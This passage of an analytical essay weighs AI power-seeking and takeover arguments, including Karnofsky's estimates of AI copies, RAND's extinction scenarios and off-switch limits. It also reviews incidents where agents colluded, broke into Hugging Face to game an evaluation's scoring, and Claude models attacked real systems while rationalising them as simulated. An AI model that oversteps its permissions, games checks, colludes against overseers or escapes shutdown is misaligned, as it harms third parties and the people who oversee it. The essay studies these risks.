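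Krakovna and Kramar then placed an agent in an unfamiliar situation where it could either shut down or carry on. They assumed that shutting down brings a reward only once, while the agent can return to certain other states repeatedly. Suppose it can reach such a state in one step and stay there, with a discount rate of 0.9. The total reward for staying is then ten times the reward for a single visit, so shutting down is better only if its reward is more than ten times that of a single visit. If we swap the two rewards, carrying on becomes better. The swap doesn't change the agent's behaviour in training, because it never visited either state there.

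With n states of this kind, the retargetability theorem implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown. With nine such states, that is at least 90%.

This is an improvement on counting every conceivable goal, but it still assumes that training picks at random among the goals that fit, and that training reveals nothing about how the agent values unfamiliar states. Developers who train an AI to accept shutdown in a thousand situations hope that it will accept shutdown in the next one too, but Krakovna and Kramar's model rules out that kind of learning. They listed both assumptions among those that future work should relax.

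*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) gives a different reason to expect trained systems to seek power, one that doesn't depend on goals being chosen at random. If an AI already has a misaligned goal and knows that its supervisors penalise bad behaviour, it may behave well during training to serve that goal. The rewards for behaving well would then reinforce the misaligned goal. This argument applies only if the AI understands its situation and already has a lasting goal, but the AI's decisions don't have to be flawless.

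### When power can predict behaviour

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) defends a limited version of the original claim. He compares positions by which outcomes an agent could bring about from each, and with what probabilities. If one position offers everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it, and may accept some risk to reach it. Survival usually offers more than death in this sense, because an agent that survives can get roughly the same result as dying by doing nothing.

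Most real choices involve trade-offs, however. Moving from Toronto to Tokyo, for example, opens up some opportunities and closes off others. Tarsney proves that no notion of power that is useful for most goals can rank every pair of options. When two options can't be ranked, we have to know something about an agent's goals to predict which it will choose.

The prediction becomes more reliable when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. Someone who could bring about any outcome would have every option that Tokyo and Toronto offer, and so would have little reason to prefer either city. Tarsney's agents maximise expected utility, so he doesn't extend the result to imperfect decision-makers as Turner and Tadepalli did. But his conclusion suggests that an agent's level of ability matters more here than whether its decisions are optimal. For a superintelligence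 that could realistically take over the world, the usefulness of power is a fairly good guide to what it would do under most goals. A weaker AI choosing between finishing a report and copying itself to another server can't gain that much power, so its choice will depend much more on the goals it learned in training.

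## Whether numbers, speed and access can replace superior intelligence

In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 post on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky argued that an AI with the abilities of a good office worker could not gain absolute power on its own, but several hundred million of them working together might. He set aside why AI systems would turn against people and considered only whether they would win if they did. He compared them to highly skilled humans on another planet, roughly as numerous as we are and multiplying fast, who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach it only through the internet. We would have good reason to worry about them even if none of them were geniuses.

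### Karnofsky's calculation

A developer has to train a model only once and can then run as many copies as its hardware allows. Training takes far more computing power than running a single copy, so a developer that has just trained the first human-level AI already has enough hardware to run a huge number of copies.

If training takes C operations (steps of arithmetic) and running one copy takes r operations per second, the computing that went into training could instead run one copy for

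C / r seconds.

Karnofsky took his figures from a report by Ajeya Cotra on how much computing human-level AI might need. He assumed that such an AI would arrive around 2036, that training it would take 10^30 operations, and that each copy would need 10^14 operations per second. With the amount of computing used for training, the developer could run one copy for 10^16 seconds (a little over 300 million years), or about 300 million copies for a year each. That is over a thousand times the staff of Google or Intel, and about 6% of the world's roughly five billion people of working age (Karnofsky's own range is 5% to 10%).

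The number of copies that the training hardware could run at once depends on how long the training took. If it took a year, the hardware could run 300 million copies. If it took four months, the hardware must be three times as fast and could run 900 million.

Karnofsky thinks the population of AI copies would then grow. Each copy might have the skills of a well-paid scientist, software engineer or trader, so the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. They could also look for ways to run more copies on the same chips. He thinks there could quickly be billions of copies, with an economy at least as big as the human one.

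The result depends heavily on the cost of running a copy. Karnofsky's figure is a tenth of Cotra's central estimate, and substituting her figure alone would reduce 300 million copies to 30 million. He notes that using all her central estimates would give even more copies, but later. *Counting AGIs*, another attempt at the calculation, allows that the world could stay virtually unchanged after human-level AI arrives. But if running costs are low, a hundred million AIs as productive as typical American workers would be roughly like doubling the US workforce.

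Money is another constraint. One critic of Karnofsky's argument calculated that 10^30 operations would have cost about $10 trillion at 2021 prices, or a tenth of the world's annual output. Karnofsky's argument therefore depends on computing becoming much cheaper or somebody being willing to spend an extraordinary amount.

### The calculation with newer figures

The largest training run that the research group Epoch AI had identified by mid-2026 was for the model Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, or one two-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. But the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 2,000-fold increase would take a little under five years.

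We can use Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (2025) to estimate how much computation AI workers need. It measures work in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably needed between 100 and 600 billion operations per token. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. But on software tasks, GPT-5 needed between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do what a person does in a day.

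At middling values of 300 billion operations per token and 2 million tokens per day, a day's work takes 6 × 10^17 operations. The computing that trained Grok 4 would be enough for about 830 million working days, or 3.3 million workers for a year. Epoch's most favourable values would give about 83 million workers and its least favourable about 400,000. This estimate combines figures for two companies' models and ignores that chips usually perform fewer operations per second when running a model than when training one. Even so, it suggests that the computing used for a 2025 training run could support about 1% of the workforce Karnofsky imagined, and these workers could do only some of a person's job.

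Epoch estimated that OpenAI's hardware in October 2025 could support 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. If each worker needed as much computing power as a human brain is thought to use, the same hardware would support only about 100,000.

A year later, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated how many AI agents the world's new hardware could run. They used the expected supply of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to work out how many chips manufacturers could make from 2025 through 2027. Running the most capable models of October 2026 nonstop, those chips could do as many hours of work as 140 to 700 million full-time employees. That equals roughly 33 to 167 million agents, since each agent would work 168 hours a week and an employee works about 40. With DeepSeek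 V4 Pro, a cheaper model, the chips could run about 1.9 billion agents, which would work as many hours as 8 billion full-time employees.

These figures are for all the chips together, whereas Karnofsky imagined a single developer. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that most AI computing probably doesn't go to the most advanced AI. If only a fifth of the new chips ran agents for customers, which Li and Bye treat as a conservative assumption, the lower and upper figures would fall to 28 million and 140 million employees.

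The capacity to run agents is growing faster than computing power. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), that capacity grew 4.6 times in a year while computing power grew 2.6 times. Much of the difference comes from newer chips, which are especially good at running agents. If OpenAI's 7 million workers multiplied by 4.6 every year, they would reach 300 million in about two and a half years, compared with nearly four years at the slower rate. Epoch expects the faster pace to slow, and newer models may need more computing for each day's work.

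Karnofsky's claim about numbers has therefore held up well. Hundreds of millions of AI workers no longer look like a distant prospect, at least if we count hours worldwide. His claim that each of them would have the skills of a capable person is less certain. Li and Bye count hours without judging quality, and the best agent still fell short of a professional on most projects in the Remote Labor Index.

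### The limits of a large workforce

If a model can't do something, 300 million copies of it may not be able to either. If a plan depends on finding a software flaw, and each copy has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of finding it in a day, ten thousand copies are almost certain to find it that day. But extra copies add nothing if finding the flaw takes an idea that the model never has. Kelly and colleagues showed with their easy questions that real models have both kinds of weakness.

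Copies don't have to stay identical, though. Epoch points out that millions of digital workers could each learn from their own experience and share the results, so all of them would learn much faster than people do. Grace's example of the Stone Age genius illustrates how shared discoveries can matter more than individual brilliance.

Speed and numbers also help with different things. If a project takes ten years of reasoning in which each step depends on the last, 3,650 copies can't finish it in a day. One copy that thinks a hundred times as fast as a person could finish in just over five weeks. But copies can divide up a search through millions of computers for weak passwords, so it hardly matters how quickly each one works if there are enough of them.

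Organising the copies would also be difficult. The critic who estimated the cost of the training run asked readers to imagine the manager of a commodity trading firm suddenly gaining a million new employees. They would all need job descriptions, supervisors and some way to avoid disrupting each other's work. A million drones watching a city might be fairly easy to manage because they all do much the same job, but even a thousand office workers have to do things in the right order and give customers and regulators consistent information.

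A hierarchy solves part of the problem. If each manager supervises ten others, a workforce of 300 million needs nine layers of management, or about 33 million managers. If each layer passes on an instruction correctly 95% of the time, the instruction reaches the bottom intact only 63% of the time. With 99.9% accuracy, it arrives intact 99% of the time. So a large population of slightly unreliable AIs could be much less effective than expected for its size, and a modest improvement in reliability could make it far more effective.

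AIs might find this easier than people do. The managers could be AIs too, and companies will have had years of practice with weaker systems. Some work, such as scientific research, may also divide neatly into separate projects. Karnofsky suggests that AIs could communicate without permission by opening email accounts. In July 2026, according to METR, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents shared an unsanctioned message board, although this falls far short of running an organisation of millions.

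The critic also doubted that the conclusion depends on such large numbers, and found a takeover plausible without them. That seems right, because a few thousand copies with what Sotala calls a crucial capability could do more damage than 300 million copies with the skills of a competent clerk.

### Off switches and rival AIs

An AI needs a computer to run on, and people can switch computers off. The most powerful machines are also concentrated in a few countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. In principle, those two countries' governments could shut down most of it.

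Karnofsky accepts that this would hinder hostile AIs, but he doesn't find it very comforting. He expects companies to spread AI throughout the economy because it is profitable, perhaps giving it control of robots and weapons. By the time anyone wanted to switch it off, doing so might be ruinously expensive. The AIs might also hide their actions, or persuade or threaten people into giving them somewhere safe to run. He expects some warning signs but doubts that people would act on them in time.

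Karnofsky thinks that running only a few human-level AIs as a precaution could create a different danger. The world would still be full of powerful computers with no AI on them, which his colleague Carl Shulman compares to dry tinder. An AI that escaped could rent or break into some of them and multiply with little competition.

The size of such a population would depend on the hardware it could get. Epoch's estimate of 7 million workers on hardware equivalent to 480,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips comes to about 15 workers per chip. An AI that secretly obtained a thousand chips could therefore run about 15,000 workers, as many as a large company employs, though again with a very wide margin of error. A group that size might steal a lot of money or attack a power grid, but it couldn't overwhelm humanity by numbers alone. To do that, it would have to expand enormously without anyone noticing, or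 get help from the AIs in the big data centres.

The risk depends partly on whether AIs would cooperate with each other. Many companies and governments have advanced AI, and each might use its own systems against any others that got out of control. Karnofsky argues that this balance of power offers no protection if the AIs all have goals different from people's and are willing to work together against us. In that case, the outcome depends on the total strength of AIs compared with that of humans.

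The reply is sound if the AIs coordinate, which Karnofsky assumed from the start. But misaligned AIs might have as little in common with each other as with us. An AI that wanted to take over would have to trust the others not to report it, and to share what they gained afterwards. Karnofsky compares this to a revolution, in which people avoid hopeless attacks on their own but join in quickly once they think they can win. Revolutions also fail when the army stays loyal. Some AIs might stay loyal to humans, though Amodei worries that they could share the flaws of those that rebel.

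Competition between countries could also make AI harder to shut down. The critic of Karnofsky's scenario expected a race between the United States and China before 2036, in which each side saw the other's lead as a threat to its survival. Governments might protect their AI hardware against attack and put it under military control, and whichever side was behind would be tempted to skip safety work. A data centre built to survive missiles might be hard for even its own government to shut down, and that government would be reluctant to try during a conflict.

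### What it would take to kill everyone

Researchers at the American think tank RAND asked what would kill every human being, rather than how powerful AI might become. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, project leader Michael Vermeer explains that they began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They then tried to disprove it by looking for such a scenario involving nuclear war, disease or climate change.

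A nuclear war would be a cataclysm, but some people would probably survive it. The nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads, and people are too numerous and too scattered for the explosions to reach them all. Burning the most flammable places on Earth would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs did, and there aren't enough warheads to irradiate all the farmland.

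RAND considered disease a plausible threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. To leave only 4,000 out of eight billion, it would have to kill 99.99995%. The researchers thought that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to total lethality, but that it would be harder to reach communities that isolated themselves when they heard what was happening.

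Ordinary climate change failed as well, because people could move towards the poles. But some greenhouse gases are much stronger than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them would make the whole planet uninhabitable. Somebody would have to produce that much without international monitors stopping them.

Vermeer concludes that an AI would have to do four things to succeed by any of these routes: aim at extinction, gain control of the relevant physical systems, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after human society had collapsed. He says none of the scenarios could happen by accident, though he thinks somebody might unintentionally create an AI with all four capabilities.

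Numbers and speed help with some of these requirements much more than with others. A large population of AIs could try to persuade many people at once and search many systems for weaknesses. But being numerous wouldn't make the AIs want to exterminate anybody, and they couldn't run power stations and chip factories without people unless they had many capable robots. Running this infrastructure without people may be the hardest requirement to meet, since an AI that killed the people who maintained its hardware would soon stop working.

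RAND's claim that extinction would require deliberate action can be reconciled with Critch and Krueger's suggestion that machines could make the Earth uninhabitable as a side effect of their own activity. RAND looked at attacks an AI might carry out in today's world, while Critch and Krueger considered AI that already had its own industry and that nobody could stop. RAND's result makes it less likely that AI would cause extinction before taking control, but it has little bearing on whether AI would cause extinction afterwards.

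*Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory (2025), argues that an AI could take control without first killing everyone, since conquerors rarely kill everyone they want to rule. In 1940, the Netherlands, with 9 million inhabitants, surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in every 8,000 inhabitants. The reply argues that once an AI had control, it could cause extinction by any method and take as long as it wanted. One reader objected that RAND had deliberately limited itself to extinction and that the reply changed the question, while another wanted a concrete example of how the AI would do it.

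The distinction between killing everyone and gaining control is a good one, but the Dutch example is weaker evidence than it seems. Germany had an army in the country when it bombed Rotterdam, and it could occupy the cities afterwards. An AI with only software could make threats, but it would need people or machines on the ground to see whether anyone obeyed. The occupation also lasted just five years, because other countries were still fighting Germany. To take permanent control of humanity, an AI would have to defeat such countries too.

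### Laboratories, factories and robots

The physical world also limits the gains from faster thinking. Once a new virus has been designed on a computer, somebody still has to make it, keep it alive and test whether it behaves as expected. Amdahl's law applies here as it does to AI research, because neither instant thinking nor more AIs would shorten the experiments.

More laboratories could run experiments at the same time, but the AI would need more buildings, materials and trained people. Karnofsky's critic made a similar point about ordinary business, where a new medicine or machine has to go through prototypes, manufacturing, trials and approval before it earns any money. Hundreds of millions of AI inventors might therefore soon have far more ideas than anyone could test. An attacker doesn't need approval or customers, but would still have to run the experiments.

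An AI might not need robots if it could pay people to do the work or trick them into it. The Existential Risk Observatory criticised RAND's report for treating generally capable robots as necessary for an attack with a pathogen. But each helper might make a mistake, become suspicious or go to the police, so a plan that needs five helpers is much easier to keep secret than one that needs five thousand.

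Robots could remove this protection. Another RAND paper warns that a software update may one day be enough to make millions of robots serve a hostile AI. In one of RAND's scenarios, AI controls robots, drones and the systems that run water and power supplies. In both cases, people build and connect the equipment for their own reasons. The AI then needs to be good enough at hacking to take it over, which is much easier than building an army from nothing.

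### Where numbers and speed are enough

Numbers and speed are most dangerous where software can do the whole job, and the clearest case is breaking into computers. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model studied repairs that hadn't yet reached users and worked out which flaws they fixed. At that price, a million dollars would pay for a thousand such attacks. The defenders had already found these flaws, so the attacker's advantage was speed.

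In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei raised the prospect of a swarm of AIs taking over the internet. A program doesn't need superior intelligence to spread or cause disruption. The Morris worm, a small program that a student released in 1988, is commonly estimated to have infected about a tenth of the computers then on the internet, and it disabled many of them by copying itself too often. Unlike the worm, a swarm of capable agents could adapt when someone blocked it.

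Keeping control of the internet would be much harder than disrupting it. Most of the devices on it are phones and ordinary computers, which are too weak to run the most capable models. The swarm could use them to attack other systems, but it would still have to run mainly in data centres, where the owners could cut the power. It would also face defenders with similar AI. So far, attackers don't seem to be having much more success against the public. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that polls in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of American adults who had experienced a cyber incident. That is somewhat reassuring about everyday cybercrime, but it is little evidence about the risk of a single large attack.

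Large numbers of human-level AIs could plausibly cause enormous financial losses and long failures of essential services. Whether these failures would kill millions depends on how long hospitals and the water and food supplies were disrupted. The AIs could also run fraud or propaganda on a huge scale, since 300 million copies would be nearly enough to assign one to every person in the United States. A biological attack would be harder to carry out, because somebody would still have to succeed in a laboratory.

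Taking permanent control or causing human extinction would require much more than a large number of clever AIs. The AIs would have to act together, keep their hardware running against opposition and eventually do without human workers. Greater intelligence might help them do this, but so would people who gave them robots, weapons and data centres that society depended on too much to switch off.

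## What imperfect AI systems have already done

In 2025 and 2026, AI systems with obvious flaws broke into companies, helped spies and contributed to a false intelligence report that nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship. No deaths have been reported from these incidents, so none was a catastrophe by Sotala's threshold of ten million deaths. But they are the best evidence so far of how flawed systems do harm in practice and what keeps the harm small.

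An AI does harm through competence when it succeeds at something difficult that it shouldn't be doing, such as breaking into a company's servers. It does harm through error when people act on its mistakes, as when a nurse gives a patient a dose that a chatbot made up. Some sceptics expect AI to stay fairly weak. If they are right, AI will do less harm through competence, but harm through error won't shrink as a result, and it could grow if people rely on weak systems for more tasks.

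### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI tested its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. Each AI agent had to break into a practice program through a specific flaw and bring back a "flag", a piece of data that proved it had got in. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible because the flaw doesn't let anyone in.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used about 1,300 transcripts to reconstruct an incident involving OpenAI's agents. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them apart. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

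Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any exercise, and they could have got a perfect score by submitting it. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym and concluded that an automated judge would read their transcripts and disqualify anyone who hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version had no such judge, but the agents didn't know that. They spent days trying to fool it, and they broke into Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how it worked.

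Early accounts, including a blog post by Willison (2026), described the motive as stealing the answers. Wijk and colleagues had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified about 60 as mainly seeking to understand the scoring and about 30 as mainly seeking solutions or records of other agents' attempts.

The attack was skilful. According to Chaos Labs (2026), the agents went from a foothold on one machine to administrator rights on several of Hugging Face's computer clusters in under 13 hours. They reached private repositories and several private database records, which they shared on the message board.

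The agents also knew they weren't allowed to do this. One agent wrote that the attack was "outside intended scope", but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. One agent refused to take part, and another continued but chose not to delete or restart Hugging Face's machines. Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered telling a human, and none that tried.

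The agents were skilled, but they constantly made mistakes. Some crashed their own runs in failed experiments. One accidentally impersonated another, and one gave the others only about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. In the period that Wijk and colleagues studied, the agents never found a general way to fool the scoring. They were far from optimal, but they still got deep into a company unrelated to their task.

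Their behaviour only partly fits the theory of power-seeking. Of the 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in gaining shared equipment or login details, which have many uses. But many agents were surprisingly willing to give up their own chances of success. Some volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their task, so that the others could learn from the results. Unlike Omohundro's chess robot, several agreed to end their runs early for the good of the group.

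The attack is also evidence about whether AIs would cooperate against people, as Karnofsky's argument assumes. Wijk and colleagues looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in. This counts against the hope that well-behaved AIs will report the others. However, about 95% of the attackers were copies of a single experimental model, and one OpenAI researcher said that agents had learned in training to collaborate in some situations. AIs from rival companies might cooperate less.

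Luck did much to limit the harm. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues don't know why. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day. OpenAI had wiped an earlier message board on 6 July, after heavy traffic from its agents caused an outage, but two days later new agents were leaving each other messages again. OpenAI reports that agents compromised more of its systems after 13 July.

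Some details of this account may be wrong. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, and copies of that model made up about 5% of the attackers. The investigators caught it making a number of errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

### Models that misjudged their surroundings

A few weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during similar exercises. Anthropic reported a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In all four, the instructions described a fictional target and told Claude that it had no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected it to the internet.

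| Model | What it got wrong | What it did | What ended the incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (early version) | Treated strangers' computers as part of the exercise | Took control of a machine, changed its settings and read one person's private information | The model used up its computing allowance |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Assumed that it could attack a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one | Downloaded user records and deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
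| Internal research model | Decided that it was in a sealed copy of the internet | Broke into other organisations' systems and downloaded files | The model recognised a real company and stopped |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Explained away signs that the internet was real | Published malicious software and got into a security firm's live database | The session timed out |

Mythos 5 worried Anthropic the most. The model planned to plant harmful code in PyPI, the public library that supplies most Python software. When it ran into the site's bot protection, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", and that attacking the real PyPI would not be okay. It then wrote that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated, and continued.

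Mythos 5 took more than a thousand further actions to get the package published. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that collect new packages to check them. One of the computers leaked login details, which Mythos 5 used to enter the firm's database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

Mythos 5 could tell that the internet was real. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly drew that conclusion about 1% of the time. Anthropic also replayed parts of the incident with stronger signs of reality added. At the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of these replays, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before.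 It abandoned its original route only when a message stated outright that the computer was on the public internet.

This makes it hard to call the incident an honest mistake. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on Claude's statements. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were reckless about the harm they might do. Tools for reading the models' internal activity weakly supported this view, but Anthropic considers those results inconclusive.

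The same excuse can fool an AI that is supposed to catch the problem. Anthropic later tested one of its new monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 transcript, and the monitor accepted the model's argument that nothing was real and no harm was being done.

Opus 4.7 made a different mistake in assuming that the organisers had arranged for it to attack the company. When Anthropic interrupted replays of the attack to ask whether the company was real, the model said yes 89% of the time. When asked who had given permission, it always conceded that it had none. The model attacked the same company in four separate runs, so the mistake looks more like a consistent fault than a random slip.

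The internal research model was the only one of the four that stopped because it realised its mistake, and it might easily have carried on. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would need about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. Anthropic doesn't know whether the chances are independent, and if they aren't, the model might have continued indefinitely.

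These transcripts also contain some good news. Anthropic found no sign that the models were hiding what they did, working with other agents or pursuing any goal beyond the exercise. Two of the models were also willing to give up. The early version of Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task eight times, but the exit command didn't work. The test system had shut down the internal research model's target on schedule. In replays where the instructions allowed that model to end a broken exercise without penalty, it always did so within four turns of discovering the problem.

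Anthropic found the first three incidents, which comprised six runs, among about 141,000 runs that might have had internet access. This low rate is less reassuring than it seems because most of those runs probably never gave a model both an impossible task and a way out. In a simulated exercise that gave models both, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Before doing so, the newer models always said, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how they would behave on the real internet.

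### An unreliable assistant for spies

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic discovered the campaign in September 2025 and believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. People chose the targets, and the group broke into a handful of them and stole data.

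Claude didn't need a bad goal to take part. The spies told it that they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing their clients' defences, and they divided the attack into small tasks that each looked innocent on its own.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, it spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. At that rate, one person could supervise 24 to 30 such attacks at once.

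In practice the spies would have managed far fewer, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have login details that turned out not to work, and it presented public information as important discoveries, so the spies had to check everything. If checking took an extra hour for each four-hour attack, one person could supervise only about three at once.

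The harm in this case came from Claude's competence. Its errors protected the victims, so a more reliable Claude would have been more dangerous if the same people had used it.

Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) reported that some security researchers thought Anthropic had exaggerated. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, said the attackers weren't inventing anything new, according to *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks*. The attackers mostly used common hacking tools, which defenders already know how to deal with.

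Anthropic agrees about the tools. But an attacker who can suddenly hit many more targets is a bigger problem than before, even with the same tools. The figure of 80% to 90% deserves more suspicion, partly because it comes from the company that sells Claude. It also measures effort rather than importance, and people still chose the targets and decided when to attack and what to steal.

Anthropic banned the group's accounts as it found them, over about ten days. The bans couldn't undo the thefts, and the spies seem to have already given other teams their access.

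### Errors in wartime

Mistakes can be far more dangerous when the people who act on them have weapons. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), a CNN article, describes a false report that circulated across the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The military made plans to intercept the ship.

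A false intelligence report, prepared with the help of AI, nearly led the US military to intercept a Chinese ship. Mehta (2026), in *US Military Nearly Intercepted Chinese Ship After AI-Generated Intelligence Error*, writes that officials discovered the error shortly before the operation. The only known consequence was wasted effort. The title of Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) claims more than the facts support, because nobody knows how China would have responded to a boarding.

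It isn't clear how much of the blame belongs to AI. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the mistake to an analyst who misidentified the cargo, and notes that CNN relied on four anonymous sources. The AI may have invented the claim or only helped write up a human error. Intelligence services made serious mistakes about weapons long before they had AI, most famously about Iraq in 2003. Either way, the forces of two nuclear powers avoided a confrontation only because somebody checked the report in time.

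AI's part in a much worse event is even less certain. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that a strike during the same war killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. American investigators considered US forces likely responsible. The US military was using Maven, an AI-enabled system from Palantir, which helped it strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

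The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* points to ageing databases and a note the military missed that said the building was a school. Press reports citing US officials also blame excessive reliance on AI. Palantir replied that there was no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time, and Amodei said in June that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played.

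Nobody has publicly established whether an AI selected the school as a target, whether a person or a program overlooked the note, or whether a slower process would have caught the mistake. The children's deaths therefore can't be counted as harm that AI is known to have caused, though AI may have contributed to them.

Speed could have contributed even if the software made no mistakes. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If ten teams had checked them all that day, each team would have had about 14 minutes per target. The military may have prepared many of the targets long before, so the actual time per target could have been much longer. But a faster system that relies on an old database will act on that database's mistakes more quickly. If one entry in a thousand is wrong, 3,000 strikes will hit about three wrong targets.

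AI could also prevent such mistakes. According to The Decoder, some targeting experts hope that automatically comparing targets with public services such as Google Maps would flag suspicious ones for a person to check.

### Whether the sandbox was to blame

Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere, thinks the debate about existential risk has drifted too far into science fiction. He sees the attack on Hugging Face as essentially an agent doing a security task in a poorly secured sandbox, an isolated environment for testing software. His comments appear in IT之家's *多名研究人员称“AI末日论”存在夸大成分* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider story.

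Others who work with software had a similar reaction. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes the attack as more about containment than about the attacker, and argues that familiar security measures still determine the outcome. Alderson's *The first known runaway AI agent* finds the agents' behaviour unsurprising, since OpenAI had told them to attack software and removed the usual safeguards.

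Better containment would have prevented most of these incidents. Anthropic believes that properly isolating the test environments would have prevented all four of its incidents. It also found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Wijk and colleagues think that OpenAI's usual safeguards would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions.

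The containment failure explains how the agents got out, but not why they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI told each agent to use one particular flaw in one particular program, and many agents acknowledged that Hugging Face was out of bounds. Calling this "an agent doing a security task" also leaves out that 700 agents organised themselves, without any instruction to do so, to attack a company nobody had mentioned to them.

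A secure sandbox also can't protect people from an AI that its owner deliberately runs outside one, and companies increasingly sell agents that work on the open internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions online. The institute had intentionally given it internet access, so a sandbox failure can't explain the actions. But the safeguards were off in that test too, so it doesn't show how the public version would behave.

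In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the attack, called it a major warning shot. Gomez and Cotra disagree more about what the attack implies for more capable agents than about what happened. Gomez has a strong case that these agents were not close to destroying humanity. They showed no sign of aiming to hurt anyone, and they lost their access as soon as Hugging Face revoked it.

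The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber says in the same Chinese summary that many people confuse AI that humans use as a tool with AI that sets its own goals. The Claude that the spies used was clearly a tool. The agents that attacked Hugging Face are harder to classify, because people set their task but the agents chose their own victim. An AI can evidently do things that nobody asked for even when its goals are not entirely its own.

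### How competence and error combine

In the attacks on Hugging Face and on Anthropic's four sets of victims, the models were good enough to break into real systems but wrong about something important, such as how OpenAI would score them or whether they had permission. The attacks depended on both the skill and the error, because a weaker model would have made the same mistakes or worse ones and failed to get in, while a model with better judgement could have broken in but would not have tried.

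Improving an AI can make it more dangerous for a while. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a weak model picks a forbidden target in 30% of its runs but can break into only 1% of those targets, so it does harm in 0.3% of runs. A better model picks a forbidden target in only 10% of runs but breaks into half of those targets, so it does harm in 5% of runs. An excellent model picks a forbidden target in 0.1% of runs and nearly always breaks in, so it does harm in about 0.1% of runs. The middle model is by far the most dangerous, even though its judgement is better than the weak model's.

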